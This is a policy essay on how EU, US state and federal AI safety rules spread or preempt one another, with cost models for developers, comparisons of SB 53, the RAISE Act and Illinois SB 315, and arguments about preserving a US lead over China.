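| Rule on training | 1,000 | 60 | 200 | 50 | 740 | 890 | Comply everywhere |
| Rule on an output filter | 1,000 | 60 | 5 | 50 | 935 | 890 | Separate version |
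| Rule on training, few EU customers | 80 | 60 | 200 | 50 | −180 | −30 | Leave |

In the last row, European revenue would cover the cost of complying in Europe, but the developer still leaves because it cannot also afford a second version or worldwide compliance.

The choice can change as a company grows. Some safeguards cost more with every additional user. Human moderation is one example, and Facebook was reported in 2021 to have between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators. Suppose the 50 in the first row is a cost of this kind, equal to 1.25% of sales outside Europe. If those sales grow tenfold, w rises to 500 while d, a mostly fixed engineering cost, may stay near 200. The developer would then do better with a separate version. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude more generally that the effect is weaker when the market outside the EU is larger. In an industry growing as quickly as AI, companies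 could therefore apply a rule worldwide at first and later only in Europe if its cost rises with each user, but not if its cost is one-off.

The calculation also assumes that a product legal in Europe is legal everywhere else. If another large jurisdiction passes a contradictory rule, the developer has to make two versions, whatever they cost. Laws that require companies to keep or process data inside the country have a similar effect, because they force companies to separate their operations anyway.

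### Why a rule on training tends to spread

A developer gathers data, trains a model on it, adjusts the model for particular uses, and then adds filters and a user interface. Two versions of the product can diverge at any of these stages, which Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. Their main finding about costs is that forking is expensive early in the process and cheap near the end.

Suppose the EU required developers to remove detailed instructions for making pathogens from their training data. A developer that wanted to keep the material for its American customers would have to train two models, then test, update and secure both. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, cost $4.6 million by one estimate, and Meta's Llama 3.1 took more than a hundred times as much computing. Once the developer has the European model, however, serving it to an American costs about the same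 as serving the other one. Maintaining two models would therefore be expensive, while offering the European model everywhere would cost little, unless the missing data made it noticeably worse at something customers pay for, such as legitimate biology.

Suppose the EU instead required the finished product to refuse questions about making pathogens. The developer could comply by adding a filter like Fable 5's classifiers and switching it on only for European users. Tesla did something similar in 2019, when it used a software update to limit its cars' driver-assistance features in Europe but not elsewhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality when the US government ordered it to in June, but under a rule tied to a market, a developer needs to know only where its users are. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that checking internet addresses would usually be enough.

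The filter makes d low. It also raises w, because filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers. A profit-seeking developer would therefore use the filter only in Europe. The developer might still use it everywhere for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or of a newspaper story about giving Europeans a safer product.

When applying a rule worldwide and limiting it to Europe both cost a company almost nothing, comparing the two costs doesn't predict which the company will do. One example is the AI Act's requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI, because adding a line of text costs almost nothing, whether it is shown to everyone or only to Europeans. Brookings predicted that most websites would show the notice to everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, and thought it would depend on whether customers came to see the notice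 as a sign of honesty.

Many regulators prefer to specify a result and let the company find the cheapest way to achieve it. For a frontier developer, that will often be a filter, which is also the easiest measure to confine to Europe. If legislators instead prescribed how to train models, the rule would spread further, but it could be a worse rule, since it may soon be out of date and may block better methods.

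Testing and security requirements can spread abroad even if they do not change how a model is trained. A developer that tests a model for European regulators is testing the same model it sells in Texas. If the tests reveal a serious fault, the developer has a strong reason to fix it everywhere, because an American court could later hold that it knew about the fault. Siegmann and Anderljung also mention that a company might instead separate its products and risk teams so that European findings do not count against it elsewhere. Security is harder to divide by region because a thief needs only one copy of a model's parameters, so there is little point in guarding only the servers that Europeans use.

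### What the AI Act requires of a foreign developer

*Article 2* extends the AI Act to foreign providers of general-purpose models. A marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that this provision survived the July 2026 amendments. The Act goes further for AI systems, the finished products built on models. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, it covers foreign providers and professional users if the system's output is used in the EU. An American company that screens job applicants for a German employer is therefore covered even if it runs its software in Ohio.

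A foreign developer must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the market there, a requirement reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative must check that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keep copies for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the law, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission a contact inside the EU, which is useful because the Act's duties for importers and distributors cover AI systems but not general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

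Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but not if they carry systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act adds further duties for models with systemic risk, which Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises. The developer must

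- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks
- monitor, report and address serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity

It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the training threshold or learning that it will do so. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties.

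Some duties on the list should spread easily beyond Europe, but others may not. Evaluations and cybersecurity concern the model itself, so they benefit users everywhere. The duty to reduce risks is less certain to spread, because a developer may be able to meet it with a filter that applies only to European users. An incident report to Brussels helps people in other countries only if it leads the developer to fix the problem there, or if the Commission shares what it learns.

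The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the developer's interface or source code. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, to take measures against a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there binding. According to the European Parliament, the July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own group's models, so one regulator can deal with both a model and the chatbot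 based on it.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties, withholds documents, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the first row of the table, with worldwide revenue of €5 billion, the maximum is €150 million. Complying everywhere would cost it €110 million. If the fine were the only risk, ignoring the rule would save the developer money on average unless the chance of receiving the maximum exceeded about 73%. But an order to withdraw the model would put €1 billion of revenue a year at risk. The Commission's strongest sanction is therefore its control of access to the market, as Bradford's theory would suggest.

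### Forecasts made while the Act was a draft

In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread through both companies' choices and other countries' laws. This was three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost two years before the EU adopted the Act.

They thought companies were particularly likely to follow the EU rules worldwide for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal technology and some systems that sort people by biometric data. A medical device company usually makes one product for the world, and changing it can mean repeating expensive safety studies. They expected the rules to spread less for credit scoring and government uses of AI, where suppliers tend to be national. They considered the Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity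 the most likely to spread.

Their forecast for general-purpose models was more conditional. They thought an effect was likely for some of these models, depending on whether the final Act would cover them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance would require changes early in training. They also thought a developer could avoid duties tied to high-risk uses by forbidding those uses. OpenAI's terms at the time, for example, barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who was eligible for credit or a job. The final Act does cover general-purpose models. Forbidding certain uses does not free a developer from the systemic-risk duties, because those duties depend on the model rather than on what customers do with it.

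Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways the Act itself could spread to other countries. Other governments may copy it because they think it is good. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies. It may also make benefits such as easier trade conditional on similar rules. And companies that already comply may lobby their home governments to adopt the same rules, so that domestic rivals face the same costs. They found that this last route, though often cited, had been demonstrated for only one EU measure, an environmental management scheme. They expected China to be more likely than the US federal government to copy parts of the Act, and thought it unlikely that American rules would be stricter than the EU's.

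### The critics and the replies

Engler accepted that the Act would have effects abroad but expected them to vary by type of system. In his Brookings analysis, he argued that software is easier to vary than factory goods, whose production lines are expensive to duplicate. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates draw on one worldwide network of users, so running them differently in Europe would be hard. A contractor that builds CV-screening software for individual employers already makes many separate models, so it could follow the European rules for its European clients and skip the expensive requirements, such as human oversight, for the rest.

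Engler's distinction is compatible with the theory, because it means that d differs between products. A frontier developer's underlying model is like LinkedIn, because the developer trains it once and uses it everywhere, while the products that other companies build on it are often like the CV-screening software. European rules should therefore have more effect outside Europe when they apply to the model than when they apply to those products.

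He also doubted that the EU would write its rules alone. The Act leaves many technical details of its high-risk rules to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments take part in that work. Supporters of the market approach can accept this and still argue that the EU's market makes companies follow a standard, even if Americans helped to draft it. But foreign involvement weakens the claim that the rules spread European values.

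*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) warns that the Brussels effect could spread the AI Act's weaknesses to other countries. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mostly on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Product safety law treats risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for dangerous machinery but less well for discrimination or surveillance, where some harms are hard to measure and others build up from many small acts. The Act also relies on private standards bodies, in which the public has little voice, to turn legal principles into technical requirements. If other countries copied these weaknesses, the EU might find them harder to correct because they would have become the international norm. Almada and Radu say this was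 already happening in negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, where the EU pushed for a text along the lines of its own Act.

The obvious reply is that a country can have other AI laws besides the Act. Brazil, for instance, could copy the product rules and add stronger protection for rights, although a legislature that has just passed a long law on AI may feel that it has dealt with the subject. The criticism matters less where companies apply the rules voluntarily, because other governments remain free to demand more. It is also weaker for frontier safety, where many of the feared harms, such as engineered diseases and attacks on power grids, are physical and severe. Even there, multiplying probability by severity is difficult because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude, and Almada and Radu could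 agree, that drafting errors in a law matter to everyone if the law may be copied around the world.

Crum, in Internet Policy Review, questions whether the EU is leading at all. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several jurisdictions face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each tries something, watches the others and copies what seems to work, so the EU learns as much from other countries as they learn from it.

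Crum argues that AI suits this theory better than data protection did. Privacy law could build on decades of earlier rules, while regulators of AI don't yet know which risks will matter most, so the Act often prescribes a procedure and leaves the substance for later. Companies and foreign parliaments can't easily adopt a standard that the EU has not yet defined. Politics has also become less favourable to the spread of EU rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, all EU members and China supported a joint statement on AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign, and the Trump administration has pressed the EU not to enforce its digital rules against American companies.

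Learning among governments mainly explains how laws come to resemble one another. It is less useful for explaining why a company sells one product worldwide, since that decision requires no foreign government to learn anything. Crum's doubt that a few giants will control the AI market applies less at the frontier, where a few already do. He also argues that companies may welcome regulation because it makes customers trust their products. That would lower w, possibly below zero, and make worldwide compliance more attractive. His point about unfinished rules is harder to answer, because a developer cannot estimate k for a duty whose content is still unclear. Crum treats the two theories as ends of a spectrum, and the details of the systemic-risk duties could well come from shared learning even if the European market then gives companies a reason to follow them.

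One argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, is that the effect fails if AI progress is fast and concentrated in a few companies. Fast progress is a problem because legislation is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was still among the most advanced language models, and gained the power to enforce it on general-purpose models more than five years later.

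Delay is also expensive because developers replace models quickly. Suppose the developer in the table earns its €5 billion from a model it will replace after a year, and European rules add a month of work before launch. Waiting everywhere would cost about €417 million in lost sales, while waiting only in Europe would cost €83 million. The developer would release the model elsewhere first, as some companies have done with new products. Non-Europeans would use the model without the European safeguards during the month when its faults are least understood.

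Siegmann and Anderljung argue that market concentration supports the theory, because a few large companies can afford the fixed cost of compliance and more easily settle on the same approach. But concentration could also weaken the theory, because a developer far ahead of its rivals might gain more by using its best model for its own research than by selling it. The revenue it could lose in Europe would then be small compared with the value of moving quickly.

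Most developers still need sales, or investors who expect sales, to pay for the next training run. The EU has also finished the slow work of legislating, and the Commission can now demand action on a new danger without waiting for another law. A foreign market has the least influence over models that a developer keeps in-house and never means to sell.

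## The case for state laws and the case for one national standard in the United States

Most leading American developers are based in California, so the state has direct authority over them, and SB 53 can require the large ones to report even on models they use only in-house. California's market of about 39 million people also gives it some leverage over developers based in Texas or France. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but no leading developer has its headquarters in either state, so their leverage comes mostly from their markets.

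Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and even people who want one disagree about whether it should override state laws.

### The car emission precedent

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described how a large, strict jurisdiction can pull others towards its standards, and called this the California Effect. His main example was car exhaust, which California began regulating in the 1960s, before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver, which the Environmental Protection Agency now grants or refuses under the Clean Air Act. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have done so.

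Carmakers therefore face at most two standards, the federal one and California's. But the federal government can take the waiver back. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress cancelling the waivers behind California's electric car rules, and California sued.

AI law has no such arrangement. No federal statute stops states from regulating frontier developers, so neither California nor the other 49 states need a waiver. The other states can also depart from California's text, so an AI developer could face many more than two standards.

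### Three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk.

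| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework and reports on new models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
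| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

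Illinois, like California, shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Reports in Illinois go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so victims cannot sue under it.

The audit is the main difference between the laws. The Illinois act has detailed rules on an auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of the audit report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's framework requirements (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), which is a narrower question than whether the developer's models are safe.

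Two California measures from September 2026 also concern outside checks. SB 813 grew out of a proposal for the state to approve independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 grew out of a proposal to register AI auditors and regulate their conduct. Both proposals addressed who may carry out the checks, whereas Illinois requires developers to undergo them.

A $1 million penalty under the state laws is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, compared with the AI Act's maximum of 3%. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity, and on a company's reluctance to be caught breaking a promise it has published, than on fines.

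Having offices in another state does not exempt a developer from these laws. SB 53 covers whoever trained the model, and the RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The Illinois attorney general can sue a San Francisco company in state court if the case arises from business the company chose to do in Illinois, such as selling subscriptions in Chicago. Other states must generally honour the resulting money judgment, although an old exception for penal judgments could give the developer grounds to resist a fine. Illinois is still in a much better position than France was against Yahoo, because federal courts can settle disputes between a state and a company based in another state.

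### The case for letting states act

The simplest argument for state laws is that Congress has not provided an alternative. Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), makes this argument in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). He points out that states have led on privacy and online safety for a decade while Congress has failed to agree. He also argues that there is no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing state laws.

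Some Republicans also support state action. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and former Google sales manager, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill did not pass the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later won a seat in the state Senate and plans to bring the bill back.

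*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" at a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026. In this view, states try different rules and Congress adopts the ones that work. The states are already trying different deadlines, and Illinois will test whether enough competent auditors exist. The federal bills of 2026 share many elements with the state laws, although those ideas were also circulating in Washington.

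But states can't run this experiment very well for frontier safety. States with different speed limits can compare road deaths, whereas the same few AI companies will be subject to all three laws at once and will sell the same models in all 50 states. If nothing goes wrong, nobody will be able to tell which law was responsible. The states can still learn which reports officials use and what an audit costs, which would help Congress write a better law.

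A state law can also work as a national one, and at little cost, because so few companies are covered. When a developer publishes its safety framework to comply with California's law, anyone can read it. An audit for Illinois, like a test for European regulators, examines a model that people elsewhere also use. If one audit can satisfy every state, a second state that requires the same audit adds little to the cost. The thousands of companies that only build products on these models have no obligations under the frontier laws.

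### The case for one standard

That argument weakens if states impose different requirements. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, warned at the December debate that states could define AI products differently and leave developers unsure which rules apply. He cited online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also said that compliance costs weigh most on small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is difficult.

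These are problems with state technology law in general, but they hardly apply to the three frontier laws so far. All three use the same computing and revenue thresholds for their heaviest duties, which exempts small businesses. The different reporting deadlines don't conflict either, because a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The greater risk is from future state laws. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, and each could write its own version.

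In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated that overriding state AI laws in favor of a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener attributes to businesses adopting AI faster. So roughly 94% of the estimated saving depends on the assumptions that state laws slow adoption and that faster adoption would make the economy grow by as much as he expects. CCIA chose both assumptions, and its members would benefit from the policy.

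The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. Wagener counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Many such laws regulate uses of AI, such as deepfakes or hiring software, and could plausibly discourage a business from adopting it. A law that requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework is much less likely to have that effect. The $600 billion figure is therefore weak evidence of what a narrow override of frontier laws would be worth.

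A better argument for one standard is that California's legislature sets conditions for models the whole country uses, although only about one American in nine lives there and people in Ohio cannot vote it out. California may also be too lenient, because the developers pay taxes there and can threaten to leave. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53 a year later.

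The federal government also has expertise that states lack. It can test a model against classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, and its intelligence agencies can investigate if foreign spies steal a model. An emergency management agency in Illinois that receives a report of such a theft can do little except pass it on. This is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it doesn't justify letting state laws lapse before Congress has acted.

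### What the Constitution allows

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can forbid states to regulate any subject within its own powers, which clearly include regulating AI sold across the country. Even without an express ban, a state law is preempted if a company cannot obey both the state law and a federal one, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Courts also sometimes find that federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

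Each of these routes needs a federal law. A president can tell agencies how to use their powers, but cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. An agency can displace state law only if Congress has given it the authority.

States also face a limit when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers used it to challenge a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so the law in effect regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa built their barns.

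The Supreme Court let the law stand and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effects fall mainly outside the state. A challenger usually has to show that the law favours local businesses, or that its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

This helps the frontier laws considerably, because California's law falls most heavily on California companies and Illinois has no leading developer to favour. But no court has settled whether a state can require an audit of work done in another state. A developer could still argue that the pork law concerned a product sold in California, while an Illinois audit examines work done in San Francisco. Illinois would answer that its residents use the resulting model.

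Contradictory state laws would be more vulnerable to court challenges. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and drivers would have had to change them on the way. If one state ordered developers to publish details of a safeguard and another ordered them to keep those details secret, a court could intervene without waiting for Congress to act.

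### From a ten-year freeze to a narrower bill

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz's version would have taken funding from states that enforced AI regulations. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. It also declared states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after a state has paid for its networks. The order put financial pressure on states but did not repeal any of their laws.

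The main target became Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending and was not a frontier law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but the state had been looking for a way to soften the law since the governor signed it with reservations in 2024.

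On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The executive order had asked the FTC to address state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs, on the theory that such laws force companies to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory is right, it hardly applies to the frontier AI laws, which require developers to publish and report information but do not dictate a model's answers.

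The next attempt in Congress had support from both parties. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft covered much more than frontier safety. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said it would override a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarks. Fiefia, who said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.

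Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), narrows the override of state law to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws on fraud or privacy. But the override, in section 9, has no end date, so within those three subjects it would last longer than the one in the June draft.

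In return, the bill would require large developers to publish frameworks and undergo yearly audits. The very largest would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give reasons, and the developer could challenge the order. This procedure is much closer to what Anthropic wanted in June than the letter it received was.

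Section 9 forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. "New" could mean obligations that states adopt later, or any that go beyond federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which suggests the broader reading. But a court would start from the act's wording and might give little weight to a summary.

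On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that reverses this part of the bill. The July version barred states from going further than the federal rules. The outline calls for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws. Trahan has not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

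### A ceiling, a floor and Illinois's audit

Suppose a developer earned $600 million last year, has spent $900 million on AI development over three years, and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its development budget could pay for such a model. The training run alone would cost about $140 million at the chip speed assumed earlier and a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100.

Illinois law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. The FRONTIER Act requires an audit only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion over three years, so a developer above the Illinois threshold but below the federal one needs an audit only under state law.

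Under the July ceiling, Illinois could not enforce its audit, because section 9 covers every AI developer, including those not subject to the federal audit. The company would then have no legal duty to be audited. Under the November floor, the Illinois audit would presumably survive, because a yearly audit protects the public more than no audit does.

The ceiling could strengthen regulation in some cases. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same three years would need a federal audit but falls outside Illinois's audit rule. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce the federal duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Illinois might therefore end up enforcing a stronger law than the one it lost.

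If the July version of the bill became law on 1 July 2027, developers would have until July 2028 to hire their first federal auditor, six months after the Illinois duty was due to begin. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for federal coverage but not lower them. If the federal rules were a ceiling, officials could therefore release a company from the federal audit while the states remained unable to require one.

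A floor raises a different problem, because courts would have to decide which law is more protective. For the largest developers, the federal check would be more demanding than the Illinois audit, because it would assess whether safeguards are adequate as well as whether the company follows its own framework. If courts compare the two laws duty by duty, the Illinois audit requirement might no longer apply to OpenAI but still apply to the smaller company in the example. If they compare the laws as a whole, they will have to weigh a stricter audit against, say, weaker protection for whistleblowers.

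### What the next Congress could pass

If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, so any bill the House passes is more likely to set a floor for state laws than a ceiling. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump, whose administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could also veto the bill. Democrats will not have the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override a veto.

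Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, warned in May that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Each new law gives another group of officials and voters something to defend, so waiting does not favour the industry.

One possible settlement, proposed by Fiefia, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This is close to the division in the July bill, and it would give Congress control over much of what his own Utah bill covers. It makes sense if Congress passes strong rules and keeps them current. If those rules turn out to be weak, the states would have given up the subject on which a mistake could kill the most people.

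Butler would prefer Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. Companies would then face one standard in practice when the law took effect, even if it was formally a floor. They could not be sure that it would last, because any state could go further the next year. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by borrowing from the Clean Air Act, letting one state exceed the federal standard and letting others adopt that state's rules only if they copied them exactly. Developers would then have at most two sets of rules to follow, and California would be the obvious choice to write the second.

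## The case that one country's rules help its rivals

A strict standard set by Congress or California would bind OpenAI and Anthropic far more tightly than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. People who put competitiveness first think this could make the world more dangerous. If a rule slows only domestic developers, they argue, foreign ones will catch up, and the most capable models will then come from companies that take fewer precautions or answer to an authoritarian government.

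The Trump administration adopted this position in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the White House, begins with the president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and one of its first headings is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". David Sacks, who led the administration's work on AI, said the United States was in an AI race and wanted to win it, according to AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025).

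Some supporters of regulation accept part of the argument. Anthropic, which wants a law on unsafe releases, also argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape everyone else's rules and norms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, or "pace" itself. But he wrote that American companies can slow only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any more. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes this passage and disputes how people use it.

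### What has to be true

The argument combines several claims, and it weakens if any of them is wrong. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, breaks it into questions. In shortened form, they are:

- Does the rule slow domestic developers, or does it mostly require what they already do?
- Would foreign developers continue at full speed, or would they follow the rule too, or slow down because they depend on American progress?
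- How far behind are they, and can they get the chips to catch up?
- Are their models less safe, and would it be worse for their government to control powerful AI?
- Would it be better to save the lead and slow down later?

Stein-Perlman thought China was very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily. He believed that leading American developers were much safer than Chinese ones, and that Chinese control of powerful AI would be moderately worse than American control, though he considered this less important than safety. He guessed that the US government should avoid slowing its leading developers much. He would change his mind if foreign developers were further behind than he believed, or if the American safety advantage were smaller. In 2023 he had only impressions of the foreign lag and the safety advantage, but government testers have since measured parts of both.

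### Which rules slow a developer

Many rules hardly slow developers. Stein-Perlman's examples are incident reporting and clearer liability for harm. Publishing a safety plan, as California and New York require, takes staff time but doesn't delay a training run. The yearly audit in Illinois is more work, but a developer can keep training while the auditor reads its records. The competitiveness argument is therefore a weak objection to the state laws that the industry most wants Congress to override.

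The argument is stronger against limits on large training runs, or against a power to suspend development like the FRONTIER Act's. Mandatory testing before launch falls in between. A developer that holds back a finished model for a month loses a month of sales, but its researchers can still use the model and start work on the next one. The delay slows its progress only if the next project also has to wait, or if the lost revenue would have funded that project.

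Some rules slow foreign rivals instead. A developer immediately loses its lead over anyone who steals its model's parameters, so a rule that makes developers guard those parameters protects the lead. Limits on publishing research or sharing parameters also make American progress harder to copy. Such limits hinder outside researchers, who need some of this material to study safety. Still, someone who cares mainly about staying ahead of China has a reason to support these rules.

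### How long a lead lasts

Suppose, using invented figures, that American developers are four months ahead of their rivals and both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. If a new rule delays the Americans once, by six weeks, their lead shrinks to about 2.6 months and stays there.

Now suppose a different rule makes the Americans 10% slower for as long as it is in force. They lose 1.2 months of progress a year, so

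time until the lead is gone = 4 months ÷ 1.2 months a year ≈ 3.3 years

The table adds a rule that stops all development for six weeks twice a year, and a lead of seven months.

| Effect of the rule | Progress lost | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay | 1.4 months, once | 2.6 months remain | 5.6 months remain |
| 10% slower | 1.2 months a year | Gone in 3.3 years | Gone in 5.8 years |
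| Two six-week stops a year | 2.8 months a year | Gone in 1.4 years | Gone in 2.5 years |

A rule that permanently slows development therefore threatens a country's lead much more than a single long delay does. This favours rules that let a government stop one dangerous model over rules that slow the development of every model a little.

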